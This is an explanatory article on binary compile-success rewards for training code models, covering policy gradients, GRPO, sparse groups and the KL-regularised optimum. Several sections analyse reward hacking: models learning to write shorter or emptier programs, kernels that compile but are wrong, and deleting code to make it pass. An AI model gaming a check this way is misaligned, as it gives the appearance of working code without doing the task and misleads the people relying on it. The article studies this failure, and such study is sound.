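# Pass/fail compiler feedback as a training reward for code models, and why it can reward avoiding errors rather than repairing them

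## Compilers, code models and reinforcement learning

A compiler translates source code, the text a programmer writes, into instructions a computer can run. It checks the code first, and if the check fails, it produces a list of error messages instead of a runnable program. Because a machine can test whether code compiles without human help, researchers have used the result as a reward when training language models to write code. Programs that compile earn a high score, programs that fail earn a low one, and training shifts the model towards whatever scored well. The researchers want the model to write better code, but its score also rises if it writes programs with so little in them that hardly anything can go wrong.

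### What a compiler checks

Here is a small Java function for the absolute value of a number, adapted from Harvard's *Common Java Errors*, a help page for programming students:

```java
public class Test {
    public static int absVal(int x) {
        if (x < 0) {
            return -x;
        }
        return x;
    }
}
```

Run `javac`, the standard Java compiler, on this file and it prints nothing. It writes the translated code to a file called `Test.class`, and silence means success. Now delete the closing parenthesis on line 3, so that the line reads `if (x < 0 {`. The output becomes:

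```
Test.java:3: error: ')' expected
        if (x < 0 {
                 ^
1 error
```

This message is a diagnostic. It gives the file, the line number, the kind of error, the line itself and a caret at the point where the compiler detected the problem. Oracle's Java tutorial explains that if there is any error, the compiler does not create a `.class` file. The program therefore cannot run, even if the other seven lines are correct.

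If we restore the parenthesis and instead change one character so that line 3 reads `if (x > 0) {`, `javac` again prints nothing and writes `Test.class`, as it did for the correct function. But `absVal(5)` and `absVal(-5)` now both return −5. This useless function gets the same compiler verdict, the yes/no answer to whether a program compiles, as the correct one. Only the version with the missing parenthesis fails, though one keystroke would fix it.

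Brackets and semicolons belong to syntax, the grammar of the language. The compiler also checks names, so a program that assigns a value to `average` without declaring that variable gets the diagnostic "cannot find symbol". It also checks types, the kinds of value that an expression can have. In an example on a University of Pennsylvania course page, a palindrome checker compares a word with the number 1, where the programmer meant the word's length, and `javac` rejects the comparison with "bad operand types for binary operator '<='". That is a slip in the programmer's reasoning, so compilers can catch some reasoning errors as well as misspellings.

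A compiler applies fixed rules to the form of a program without working out what the program will do. Harvard's page shows this with another version of `absVal`, which returns `-x` if `x < 0` and then, in a separate test, returns `x` if `x >= 0`. One of those conditions always holds, so the function would always return a value. But `javac` rejects it with "missing return statement", because its rule for returns ignores the arithmetic. It also accepts a program that will crash when run because it reads past the end of a list. Oracle's specification of the language explicitly distinguishes errors that a compiler can and must detect from those it cannot. A compiler is even less able to check whether the program does the task, since nobody gives it a description of the task.

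Nor do diagnostics count mistakes. In one of Harvard's examples a single missing brace sets off five of them.

### How a code model writes a program

A code model is a language model that has learned from large amounts of source code. It writes in tokens, short pieces of text such as `return`, an opening bracket or part of a variable's name. Given a prompt and the tokens written so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A sampling routine draws one, appends it, and repeats until the model produces an end marker. The probability of a whole program $y$ for a prompt $x$ is then the product of the probabilities of its tokens, as Wang, Zhangzeng and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Code LLMs with Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation*, set it out:

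$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Because the routine draws at random, the same prompt yields different programs on different attempts. The model can therefore be thought of as a probability distribution over programs, which is called a policy in reinforcement learning.

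Ordinary training teaches a code model to predict the next token of code that people wrote. *Coarse-Tuning Models of Code with Reinforcement Learning Feedback* (Jain, Adiole et al., 2023) argues that this treats one reference solution as the answer when many programs would work, and ignores how each declaration changes what later lines may legally contain.

Jain and colleagues also found that a model's compile rate, the share of its programs that compile, can be far higher than its pass rate, the share that pass tests comparing their results on chosen inputs with the right ones. They used short Java problems with three tests each. Of the programs written by CodeGen, a model with 350 million parameters (small even for 2023), 60.68% compiled, 54.63% ran through the tests without crashing, and 4.54% passed.

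Both measures can also allow several attempts, where a problem counts as solved if at least one of $k$ programs succeeds. With 100 attempts, CodeGen produced at least one compiling program for 94.32% of the problems and at least one passing program for 11.34%. Current models do far better, and the gap will be narrower for them, but it can't turn negative because a program has to compile before it can pass.

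### Turning a verdict into an update

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several programs, something scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make the better-scored programs more likely. *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Shojaee, Jain and colleagues, 2023) describes each token as an action, and the prompt plus the tokens so far as the state. The compiler's score arrives only when the program is complete. Where a problem has no tests, the reward is +1 for a program that compiles and −1 for one that does not. A reward with one value for every program that compiles and another for every program that does not is a binary compile reward.

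The aim is to maximise the average reward $r(y)$ over the programs that the policy writes. There is an obstacle: nobody can differentiate a compiler. No calculus gives the change in its verdict when a parameter moves by a small amount. The policy gradient gets round this by differentiating only the model's own probabilities:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[(r(y) - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

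$J$ is the average reward. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction to move the parameters to make program $y$ more likely. The factor in front of it, called the advantage, sets the sign and size of the step. $b$ is a baseline, in the simplest case the average reward of the batch. Programs that score above the baseline become more likely, and programs that score below it become less likely.

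Subtracting a baseline from the reward reduces noise in the update without changing its average direction. The probabilities of all possible programs add up to one, so the effect of subtracting the same amount from every program's reward averages to zero. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that the noise is worst when rewards are sparse and most samples score zero or one, which largely describes compiler feedback.

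Suppose the model writes eight programs for one prompt and two of them compile. If a program earns 1 for compiling and 0 for failing, the average reward is 0.25, so each compiling program has an advantage of 0.75 and each failing program has an advantage of −0.25.

For some years the standard algorithm was PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which trains an extra network, typically about as large as the policy itself, to predict the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimisation or GRPO, which drops the extra network and compares each sample with the others for the same prompt:

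$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

$G$ is the number of samples in the group (64 in *DeepSeekMath*) and std is the standard deviation of their rewards. GRPO gives every token in program $i$ the same advantage $A_i$, so it penalizes the correct lines of a failing program as much as the faulty one. It also keeps PPO's clipping, which removes the incentive to move a token's probability too far on one batch of samples.

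With a binary reward, the formula is simple. If a share $p$ of the group compiles, each compiling program gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each failing one gets $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. For two successes in eight, that is 1.73 and −0.58. For seven in eight, it is 0.38 for the successes and −2.65 for the one failure. The reward values cancel out, so under GRPO, rewards of +1 and −1 give the same advantages as 1 and 0. If all eight programs fail, or all eight compile, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Lambert notes that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all samples agree. Some trainers omit the division for that reason, but the model then learns less from hard prompts where only one attempt succeeds.

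The remaining piece is the KL penalty, a charge for moving the policy away from the base model, meaning the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The trainer then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

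where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the base model and $\beta$ sets the price. In practice, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lays out, trainers often estimate the charge one token at a time, from the difference between the two models' log-probabilities. The usual motive is distrust of the reward: a policy that chases an imperfect score without restraint may find its flaws. Shojaee and colleagues add another, that the model should not lose what it learned in its earlier training.

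The KL penalty is small at the setting *DeepSeekMath* used, $\beta = 0.04$. In the formula above, a program that has become four times as likely as it was under the base model incurs a penalty of about 0.06, against a reward of 1 for compiling. Many recent recipes have no KL penalty at all. Lambert reports that trainers of reasoning models often switch it off, and *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists the GLM-4.5 and Olmo models as examples. A weak or missing penalty matters more than usual with a compile-only reward, because the penalty is then the only term in the objective that discourages drift towards emptier programs.

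### Why trainers reach for the compiler

Compiler feedback is appealing mostly for practical reasons. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of lessons from training runs, recommends rewards that a deterministic program can compute, because they are consistent, immediate and almost free, and need no second model as a judge. Tests can provide such rewards too, but somebody has to write them. Jain and colleagues think it unrealistic to expect thorough tests for the wide variety of published code, and human graders would need to be programmers, which makes them slow and expensive. A compiler needs only the code, so Jain and colleagues could train on about 75,000 Java programs without using any tests in that stage of training.

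Jain and colleagues found that analysing the code could become a bottleneck during training, so they kept to standalone programs, with no outside packages to load. Compiling has nonetheless remained a convenient reward signal. *RLPF* (2026), which trains models to write fast code, still uses it as one level in a scale of partial rewards for programs that fail.

*What Broke &amp; Why* also makes the stronger claim that computed rewards leave the policy no gap to exploit when the check is itself the goal. That is right, but it doesn't cover compiling, because hardly anyone wants a program merely to compile. The `absVal` that returns −5 for 5 compiles, but it doesn't compute an absolute value.

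### Reward or text

"Compiler feedback" can mean error messages given to the model as input or a reward used to train it. If a model writes the `absVal` with the missing parenthesis and the trainer uses the compiler's output as a reward, the whole diagnostic is reduced to a single number, say 0. The training procedure compares that number with the scores of the other samples and adjusts the parameters. The model never receives the words "')' expected" or the line number as input. In the usual single-turn setup, as Lambert describes it, prompts come from a fixed dataset and nothing the model writes affects the next one.

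The alternative is to put the compiler's diagnostic in the prompt with the failed program and ask for another attempt. The model can then use the error message and line number, and may well restore the missing parenthesis. But its parameters don't change, so given a similar task in a fresh prompt, it is as likely to drop a parenthesis as before.

Multi-turn training can combine diagnostics with rewards: the model reads a diagnostic, revises its program and earns a reward for the revision. Jain and colleagues use an intermediate approach. They cut a failing program off at the first compilation error and place a reward of −1 at that point, so the error's location determines which tokens are penalized, but the model does not read the compiler's text.

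## What a pass/fail verdict leaves out

A binary compile reward of +1 or −1 gives every failing program the same score. Suppose the prompt asks for a Java program that reads a file of exam marks and prints the averages, and the model writes three answers. The first is 60 lines long and correct except for a missing semicolon. The second has twenty type errors because it stores the marks as text and then uses them in arithmetic. The third is random characters. All three get −1, even though a programmer could fix the first in seconds.

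### Distance and location

The score doesn't measure how much work it would take to make a program compile. If the three answers are in a group of eight in which one other program compiles, GRPO gives that program an advantage of 2.65 and each of the seven failures −0.38, so the near miss gets the same penalty as the random text. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) met this problem in *Kevin*, when they trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on graphics chips. Any kernel that failed to compile or gave wrong results scored zero. When the model had only one attempt at each task, its reward stopped rising after about 50 training steps. The failed kernels were "often a syntax or compilation fix away" from working, and the zero score discouraged the model from writing them.

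The score also lacks location, meaning which tokens caused the failure. A 60-line program might have 600 tokens, and under GRPO all 600 get −0.38 for one missing semicolon. The location is not entirely lost, because training averages over many samples. With rewards of 1 and 0, the plain policy gradient pushes a token, on average, in proportion to how much it changes the chance of compiling:

$$P(\text{compiles} \mid x, y_{\le t}) - P(\text{compiles} \mid x, y_{<t})$$

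Starting the next statement without the semicolon lowers the program's chance of compiling from, say, 0.7 to 0. Later tokens leave it at 0, so the training updates for the remaining lines eventually cancel out, but only over many samples, including some that handle line 41 differently. Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* describes this as correlating rewards with actions over hundreds or thousands of attempts, when the evaluator often knew the cause of the failure from the start.

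An experiment by Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair*, gives some idea of how much information about location helps. They trained agents to fix code that fails to compile, in attempts that ran to about 13,000 tokens. They then continued training from one checkpoint in two runs, using the same reward to rank whole attempts. One run gave every token of an attempt the same weight. In the other, a stronger model scored each step and the trainer weighted the tokens accordingly. The run without step scores ended with 48% correct repairs and an average of 23.5 steps per attempt, compared with 53% and 17 steps for the run with them. The stronger model could make judgements that a compiler can't, so line numbers alone might help less.

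### When all eight attempts fail

On hard tasks, the samples may include no compiling program to compare the failures with. If 2% of samples compile and the trainer draws eight per prompt, the chance that all eight fail is $0.98^8$, or about 85%. GRPO's formula then divides zero by zero, and *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes that standard implementations set every advantage to zero. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026) points out that a KL penalty, if there is one, stays active. Any update from that prompt therefore only pulls the model back towards the base model.

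In general, if each sample compiles with probability $p$, a group of $G$ samples has a uniform reward with probability

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

| Compile rate | Uniform groups, 8 samples | Uniform groups, 64 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 85% | 27% |
| 6% | 61% | 2% |
| 20% | 17% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | under 0.1% |
| 90% | 43% | 0.1% |
| 98% | 85% | 27% |

Larger groups help a great deal, but generating 64 samples takes about eight times as much compute as generating eight. With groups of eight and a 2% compile rate, about 85 of every 100 prompts yield no compiling program, 14 yield exactly one, and one yields two or more. Nearly everything the model learns therefore comes from lone successes, each with an advantage of 2.65. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) warns that a lone success gets this large weight even when it was luck. With a compile-only reward, the lucky program may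 be the one with the least code, so the reward can encourage the model to write less, as the next section discusses.

Uniform groups are more common than the table suggests, because it is calculated as if every prompt were equally hard, and real prompts vary. In *When Does Execution Feedback Transfer?* (Yao, 2026), a student project on arithmetic puzzles, the starting model solved 8.6% of puzzles on the first try. At that rate, the formula predicts that 49% of groups of eight would fail entirely, but the measured share was 59.2%. In the Java experiments by Jain and colleagues, most of CodeGen's programs compiled, yet for 5.68% of the problems none of 100 attempts did. That would almost never happen if the problems were equally hard. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) points out that better prompt selection can shift effort to prompts where the model sometimes succeeds, but can't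 create a gradient on a prompt where it never does.

In kernel writing, often every kernel in a group fails, so the group gives no gradient. In *AMDKernelVault*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) take 6% as a typical initial success rate and calculate that a little over 60% of groups of eight would give no gradient. *MusaCoder* (2026) also reports that groups in which every kernel fails are frequent.

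In *NKI-Agent*, Tang, Huan and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a model to write kernels for Amazon's Trainium chips, with four attempts per group. They call the reward a binary compilation reward, though they also describe it as giving +1 for a correct kernel and −0.5 for a failure. The compile rate stayed at roughly 10–15% throughout the 200 training steps. At those rates, half to two thirds of the groups would contain no kernel that compiled. After GRPO, the model solved 23 of 150 tasks in a single attempt, down from 29. Tang and colleagues suspect that the reward was too sparse, with no signal between "almost compiles" and "completely wrong". That is plausible, but they ran the experiment once and didn't try a graded reward, so a low learning rate or too few steps could also explain why the compile rate stayed flat.

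Better measurements come from mathematics, where the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, trained six models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and found uniform rewards in 28–45% of groups. Across 245 training set-ups, the share of uniform groups in the first 100 steps accounted for 62% of the variation in final accuracy. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a similar link, a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems with no correct attempt and the model's relative performance. Some of this is surely not cause and effect, because a weak model on hard problems will have many uniform groups and a low final score whatever the trainer does about the groups.

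### What a fixed baseline does instead

GRPO gets no update from a group of eight failing programs because its baseline is the group's average reward, which equals the reward each program received. With a fixed baseline, the result depends on the reward values. Suppose the baseline is 0. If passing earns 1 and failing earns 0, each failing program has a weight of 0, so there is still no update. If failing earns −1 instead, each has a weight of −1, and the trainer makes all eight less likely. The freed probability goes to programs the model didn't write this time, which may be no better.

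On a prompt where nothing ever compiles, these pushes average to zero over many samples, so each one is pure noise. At a 2% compile rate, the signal is real but faint. The average reward is −0.96. The average squared weight on a program is 1 with a baseline of 0 and 0.078 with a baseline of −0.96, so the fixed baseline of 0 makes the update roughly thirteen times as noisy. PPO's extra network would learn to predict roughly −0.96, which leaves each failure with a weight of only about −0.04.

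Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) compared a plain policy gradient, with rewards of +1 and −1, to GRPO on mathematics problems in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, using four answers per prompt. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the plain policy gradient reached an average accuracy of 53.9% and GRPO reached 56.3%. With a smaller Llama model, the figures were 24.2% and 28.4%. By changing one ingredient at a time, they traced most of GRPO's advantage to its skipping of prompts with only wrong answers. Dividing by the standard deviation hardly mattered. This suggests that when every answer to a prompt is wrong, it is better to make no update than to make the one a fixed baseline would give.

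He and colleagues found the opposite. When every answer in a group was wrong, they included invented positive rewards in the group's average, which gave each real answer the same negative advantage, much as a fixed baseline would. Accuracy on a set of 500 mathematics problems rose from 58.6% to 63.2%. The two experiments differ in model, group size and penalty size, and neither involves code. It is therefore still unclear whether a model should learn anything from eight programs that all failed to compile.

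### When everything compiles

At a compile rate of 98%, in the bottom row of the table, 85% of groups of eight are uniform, the same share as in the top row. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe for reasoning models, reports that the number of prompts with only correct answers keeps growing during training, so each batch contains fewer prompts the model can learn from. *What Broke & Why* recommends logging the share of uniform groups from the first step, because learning can stop while the usual charts still look healthy. This happens early with a compile-only reward, since compiling is easier than passing tests. Li and colleagues removed the simplest tasks from their training data partly to avoid uniform groups.

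*DAPO* addresses this by drawing extra prompts until the batch is full, discarding those whose answers are all right or all wrong. This was the last of several changes to the recipe, and it raised the score on a mathematics competition from 42 to 50. In a comparison by He and colleagues, generating samples this way took 1.8 times as much computation as with ordinary GRPO. When the reward is for compiling, the trainer also discards any prompt for which all eight programs compile, even if none of them does the task.

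### CompCoder

The early example of this reward is CompCoder, a system that Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Compilable Neural Code Generation with Compiler Feedback*, built on CodeGPT, a small code model. They trained it in three stages:

1. They fine-tuned CodeGPT on examples of the task.
2. They applied PPO with a reward of +1 for a program that compiles and −1 for one that doesn't, plus a KL penalty.
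3. They added a discriminator, a small network that reads the model's internal representation of a finished program and predicts whether it will compile. They trained it together with the model, on the model's own five most likely answers to each prompt.

After the first round, training alternated between the second and third stages. Once trained, the model writes several candidates, and the discriminator picks the one it rates most likely to compile.

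The average compile rate rose from 44.18% to 89.18% on code completion, where the model supplied the last 25 to 45 tokens of a Python function. The rate rose from 70.3% to 96.2% on text-to-code generation, where the model wrote a whole function from a description. The compiler in these experiments was `codeop`, a Python module that checks whether text is valid Python. Unlike `javac`, it doesn't check types or undeclared names, so the gains were mostly in syntax.

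The headline figures combine the effects of the reward and the discriminator. Wang and colleagues separated them for one setting, the completion of 25 tokens:

| Version | Compile rate |
|---|---|
| CodeGPT, fine-tuned | 46.84% |
| with the compile reward only | 76.48% |
| with discriminator training only | 64.88% |
| with the reward and discriminator training | 83.14% |
| with discriminator training and selection, no reward | 81.96% |
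| full CompCoder | 94.48% |

The reward alone adds 29.64 points to CodeGPT. When added to a system that already has the discriminator, it contributes 12.52 of the total gain of 47.64. The experiment therefore doesn't establish a single figure for the reward's share of the text-to-code improvement, which ranges from about a quarter to three fifths depending on the order in which the components are added.

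At CompCoder's compile rate of 47%, fewer than 1% of groups of eight outputs would all compile or all fail, so sparse rewards were not a problem. Wang and colleagues also knew that a blank string compiles, so they counted whitespace as a failure and set a minimum output length. Their other measure, similarity to the original code, barely changed (64.47 to 64.53). They didn't run any tests on the programs, so nobody knows how many worked.

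### Reasons to keep the reward binary

A binary reward is hard to dispute because nobody has to decide which of two broken programs is better. That decision is difficult because a program with twenty type errors may need only one changed declaration, while a program with a single error may need a redesign. *DAPO* uses a fixed ±1 rule for right and wrong answers because learned reward models are prone to reward hacking, where a model raises its score without doing the task better. Stanford AI Lab favours richer feedback but acknowledges that dense rewards are hard to design and also open to reward hacking.

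A binary reward also has no weights to tune. Liu and colleagues give a reward of 0.4 for compiling, 1.0 for correct results and up to 1.5 for speed, and they had to choose each of those values. Baronio and colleagues tried rewarding intermediate steps such as compiling, and the model began to produce kernels that compiled but were incorrect. They went back to rewarding only correct kernels, with higher rewards for faster ones. This is evidence for a strict reward condition, but against using compilation as that condition.

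Grading failed answers doesn't always prevent groups in which every answer gets the same reward. When Yao gave partial credit for failed puzzles, first-try success rose from 8.6% to 12.0%, but groups with no usable signal remained common during training. About 98% of the starting model's failures were of one kind, a valid sum with the wrong total, which may have left few differences for partial credit to reflect. However, *SLAI T-Rex-V2* gives different scores to different kinds of failure on planning and scheduling problems, and it beats a binary reward by 10.35 points at the first attempt. Its full design also leaves out answers that ran out of time or space, so the gain can't be credited to grading alone.

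A trainer can reduce sparsity without changing the reward by first fine-tuning the model on working examples. Liu and colleagues report that this raised their model's initial success rate from about 15% to about 51%. Without this step, the final share of correct kernels was 8.5% instead of 33.2%. At a 51% success rate, almost every group of eight attempts contains both successes and failures, but a program missing a semicolon still gets the same score as random text.

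## Why a pass/fail reward favours simple programs

Under a binary compile reward, a model can raise its score by making fewer mistakes per line, or by writing fewer lines in which to make them. The argument that training will push it towards emptier programs runs as follows:

1. The reward depends only on whether the program compiles.
2. The model is fallible, so each line it writes has some chance of containing an error that stops compilation.
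3. Longer programs, and programs that use more of the language and its libraries, contain more chances for such an error.
4. The model chooses what to write, and nothing in the reward holds the content fixed.

Simpler programs therefore earn a higher reward on average, so training makes them more likely. Jain and colleagues foresaw the extreme case, in which a model avoids errors by ending the program immediately.

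### Five lines or fifty

Suppose each line a model writes has a 98% chance of being free of compilation errors, independently of the other lines. A program of $n$ lines then compiles with probability $0.98^n$, which is 90% for five lines and 36% for fifty. If the reward is +1 for compiling and −1 for failing, the five-line program receives 0.81 on average and the fifty-line program receives −0.27.

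For the exam-marks prompt, a fifty-line answer might open the file, convert the text to numbers, handle blank entries and do the arithmetic. A five-line answer might only print "Average: 0". On these figures, the five-line answer has a much higher expected reward, even though it is useless.

For small error rates, $0.98^n$ is close to $e^{-0.02n}$, so the compile rate depends on the error rate multiplied by the length, which is the expected number of mistakes. For its fifty-line programs to compile 90% of the time, the model would have to cut its errors from 2% of lines to 0.2%. It could get the same reward by writing five-line programs at its current error rate. That mostly means learning to stop early, while cutting errors tenfold means learning many separate facts, such as which methods a class has and what types they return.

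The reward favours whatever code the model rarely gets wrong. Writing less is the most obvious way to avoid errors, but a simple program can also be long. Fifty lines that each print a fixed message are probably less likely to fail to compile than five lines that call an unfamiliar library.

### Do longer programs fail more often?

They do, though less steeply than the formula implies. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, asked eight models to write programs for industrial controllers, in a language called Structured Text. They grouped the 301 tasks by the length of a reference solution:

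| Lines in the reference solution | Compile rate |
|---|---|
| 1–20 | 90.83% |
| 21–40 | 88.62% |
| 41–80 | 72.92% |
| over 80 | 72.69% |

If every line had the same chance of failing, a compile rate of 91% for programs of up to 20 lines would imply a rate of at most 68% for programs of more than 80 lines. The actual rate was 73%. Pooling strong and weak models flattens the curve somewhat, and the models may have written shorter programs than the reference solutions. But the compile rate hardly changes between the last two groups, which a constant risk per line doesn't seem to explain.

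Translation between programming languages is a useful check because the source program determines what the translation must contain. *Enhancing Large Language Models in Long Code Translation* (Li, Du and Li, 2025) found that compilation success fell markedly as the input got longer, for both small and large models. Longer inputs are also harder to understand, so even here the drop isn't due only to having more lines to get wrong.

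The formula is common for tasks with many steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) states that it assumes each step has the same accuracy, steps are independent, and the model never corrects itself. Measured models violate these assumptions. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats the formula as only a baseline, since dependence between errors can push the true success rate well above or below it. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) suggests that long tasks tend to either go fine or go badly wrong. Errors in code plausibly also cluster in some programs but not others, since a model that misremembers a library may get every call to it wrong.

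A pass/fail reward still favours simple programs if the compile rate falls with complexity, even if the fall isn't exponential. A slower fall makes the incentive to write simple programs weaker.

### Avoidance and repair

Error avoidance means raising the compile rate by writing programs with fewer chances of error. Error repair means turning a failing program into a working one that still does its task. If the fifty-line exam-marks program lacks a semicolon on line 41, repairing it means adding the semicolon and leaving the other 49 lines unchanged. A model that avoids errors would instead have written a shorter program without that line.

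The requirement that the program still does its task matters, because deleting the faulty code is often the quickest way to make a program compile. Li and colleagues, whose agents do repair programs, warn that a reward based only on compiling would treat commenting out code the same as fixing it.

In single-attempt training, the model can't repair anything because it never receives a broken program to work on. *From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (2026) likewise describes ordinary code generation as giving the model one chance, with only the task and its initial context to refer to. A reward can only reinforce actions the model takes, so a compile reward can't directly reinforce repair in this setting.

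A model that reasons at length before answering may still do a kind of repair by drafting code, noticing a mistake and correcting it, although it has no compiler diagnostic to work from. A model that learns where semicolons go may well also get better at restoring missing ones. But that would be a side effect that the trainer doesn't measure, and a model that learned to write five-line programs instead would score just as well.

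### A model that never errs

This argument depends on the model sometimes making mistakes. If it never did, its fifty-line programs would get the same reward as its five-line programs, and the reward would not favour either.

| Lines free of errors | 5-line programs that compile | 50-line programs that compile | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 0.5% | 58.5 points |
| 98% | 90% | 36% | 54 points |
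| 99.9% | 99.5% | 95.1% | 4.4 points |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

A compile reward therefore allows simple programs without requiring them, and it favours them only if the model makes mistakes. When the model gets 99.9% of lines right, simple programs have only a small advantage. That advantage also affects training less often, because in about two thirds of groups of eight fifty-line programs, every program would compile, and those groups give GRPO no training signal.

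Today's models are somewhere in the middle of the table, depending on the language. In tests by Chen and colleagues, 96.68% of GPT-5.5's programs compiled at the first attempt, compared with 69.10% of Qwen3-Coder-Next's. The incentive is strongest for small models, unfamiliar languages and long programs, which are also the cases where a trainer is most likely to want a compile reward.

### What the KL penalty would preserve

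A KL penalty, which the analysis so far has left out, penalises the model for moving away from its starting policy. Its effect on the optimal policy has an exact formula.

Write $a(y)$ for the base model's probability of writing program $y$, leaving the prompt out of the notation. Let $b(y)$ be the compiler verdict, 1 if $y$ compiles and 0 if it doesn't. The trainer wants the distribution $\pi$ that maximises

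$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,b(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log\frac{\pi(y)}{a(y)}$$

subject to the probabilities adding up to one. The standard method, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out for rewards in general, is to add a multiplier $\lambda$ for that constraint, differentiate with respect to each $\pi(y)$ and set the result to zero:

$$b(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{a(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

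Rearranging gives $\log \pi(y) = \log a(y) + b(y)/\beta$ plus a constant that is the same for every program. The optimum is therefore

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, a(y)\, e^{b(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The form is older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to work on control theory from 2005 and 2007, and physicists know it as the Boltzmann distribution.

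For two programs that both compile, the factor $e^{1/\beta}$ is the same, so it cancels from their ratio:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi^*(y')} = \frac{a(y)}{a(y')}$$

If the base model was three times as likely to write one compiling program as another, the optimal policy is too. The reward only raises the probability of programs that compile relative to those that don't. At $\beta = 0.04$, the setting in *DeepSeekMath*, it does so by a factor of $e^{25}$, or about 70 billion, so failing programs almost disappear. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves that as $\beta$ shrinks, the optimum approaches the base model conditioned on success, which is what you would get by sampling from the base model and discarding whatever fails to compile. He also shows that, of all distributions that never fail, this is the closest to the base model in KL terms. Korbak, Elsahar and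 colleagues (2021) had already made this distribution an explicit training target in *Energy-Based Models for Code Generation under Compilability Constraints*.

Suppose the base model writes five-line and fifty-line programs equally often, and each line is 98% reliable. Of every 1,000 programs, about 452 of the 500 short ones and 182 of the 500 long ones compile. Discarding the failures leaves about 634 programs, of which 71% are short.

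Even the optimal policy shifts towards simple programs, but only moderately. An even split between short and long programs becomes 71:29 rather than 100:0, because the long programs that compile remain. With the compile rates that Chen and colleagues measured for their shortest and longest groups, an even split would become only 56:44. If the base model never fails, conditioning on success removes nothing, so the optimal policy is the base model itself.

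### What the optimiser adds

The formula gives the best policy among all possible distributions. Training has to reach that policy by adjusting parameters, and some changes are much easier to learn than others. To reach 71:29 with no failures, the model must keep writing fifty-line programs while learning to write only the ones without mistakes, which requires even more than the tenfold cut in errors described earlier.

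Consider the opposite extreme, a model that can learn which length to write but can't become any more reliable. Its short programs go on compiling 90.4% of the time and its long ones 36.4%. The same derivation applies, with the choice of length in place of the choice of program and the compile rate for each length as its reward. Starting from an even split, the optimal odds of short to long are

$$e^{(0.904 - 0.364)/\beta}$$

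At $\beta = 0.04$ that is roughly 700,000 to one.

| $\beta$ | Short programs, if the model can learn anything | Short programs, if it can learn only length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 63% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 75% |
| 0.1 | 71% | 99.5% |
| 0.04 | 71% | over 99.99% |

The reward and penalty are the same in both columns, but only one assumes the model can learn to write long programs well. When the penalty is weak, that assumption accounts for nearly all the difference in results. Real models presumably fall between the columns. They can learn both to write shorter programs and to write long ones well, but at the start of training the signal about length is clearer. The average reward is 0.63, with short programs averaging 0.27 above it and long ones 0.27 below, so every batch containing both provides evidence about length. Any particular mistake, such as calling a method that doesn't exist, appears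 in only a few samples.

Dymetman gives a more general version of this argument, with a toy experiment small enough to compute exactly. The model writes three digits, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence is valid if the first and last digits match. The base model produces a valid sequence about 35% of the time. In the trained model, the last digit depends only on the middle one, so the model has no direct way of matching it to the first. At $\beta = 0.2$, training put 97% of the probability on 000, 111 and 222, where copying the previous digit is enough. At $\beta = 0.1$, it put 97% on 000 alone. The base model conditioned on success would have given about 49% to the six valid sequences with a different middle digit, which the trained model rarely produced. Those six are the toy's equivalent of complicated programs, since the first and last digits must match even though the one between them differs.

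The handicap only partly explains the collapse. Dymetman repeated the exercise with a model that could represent the ideal distribution exactly, and with a small penalty it still collapsed. The steep early gain from validity pulled it towards a single sequence before it got near the ideal. Starting from a solution for a larger $\beta$ greatly reduced the collapse, which suggests that trainers might do better to lower the penalty gradually. But the task involved only three digits, which is much simpler than writing Java, and how far a large model would collapse is an empirical question.

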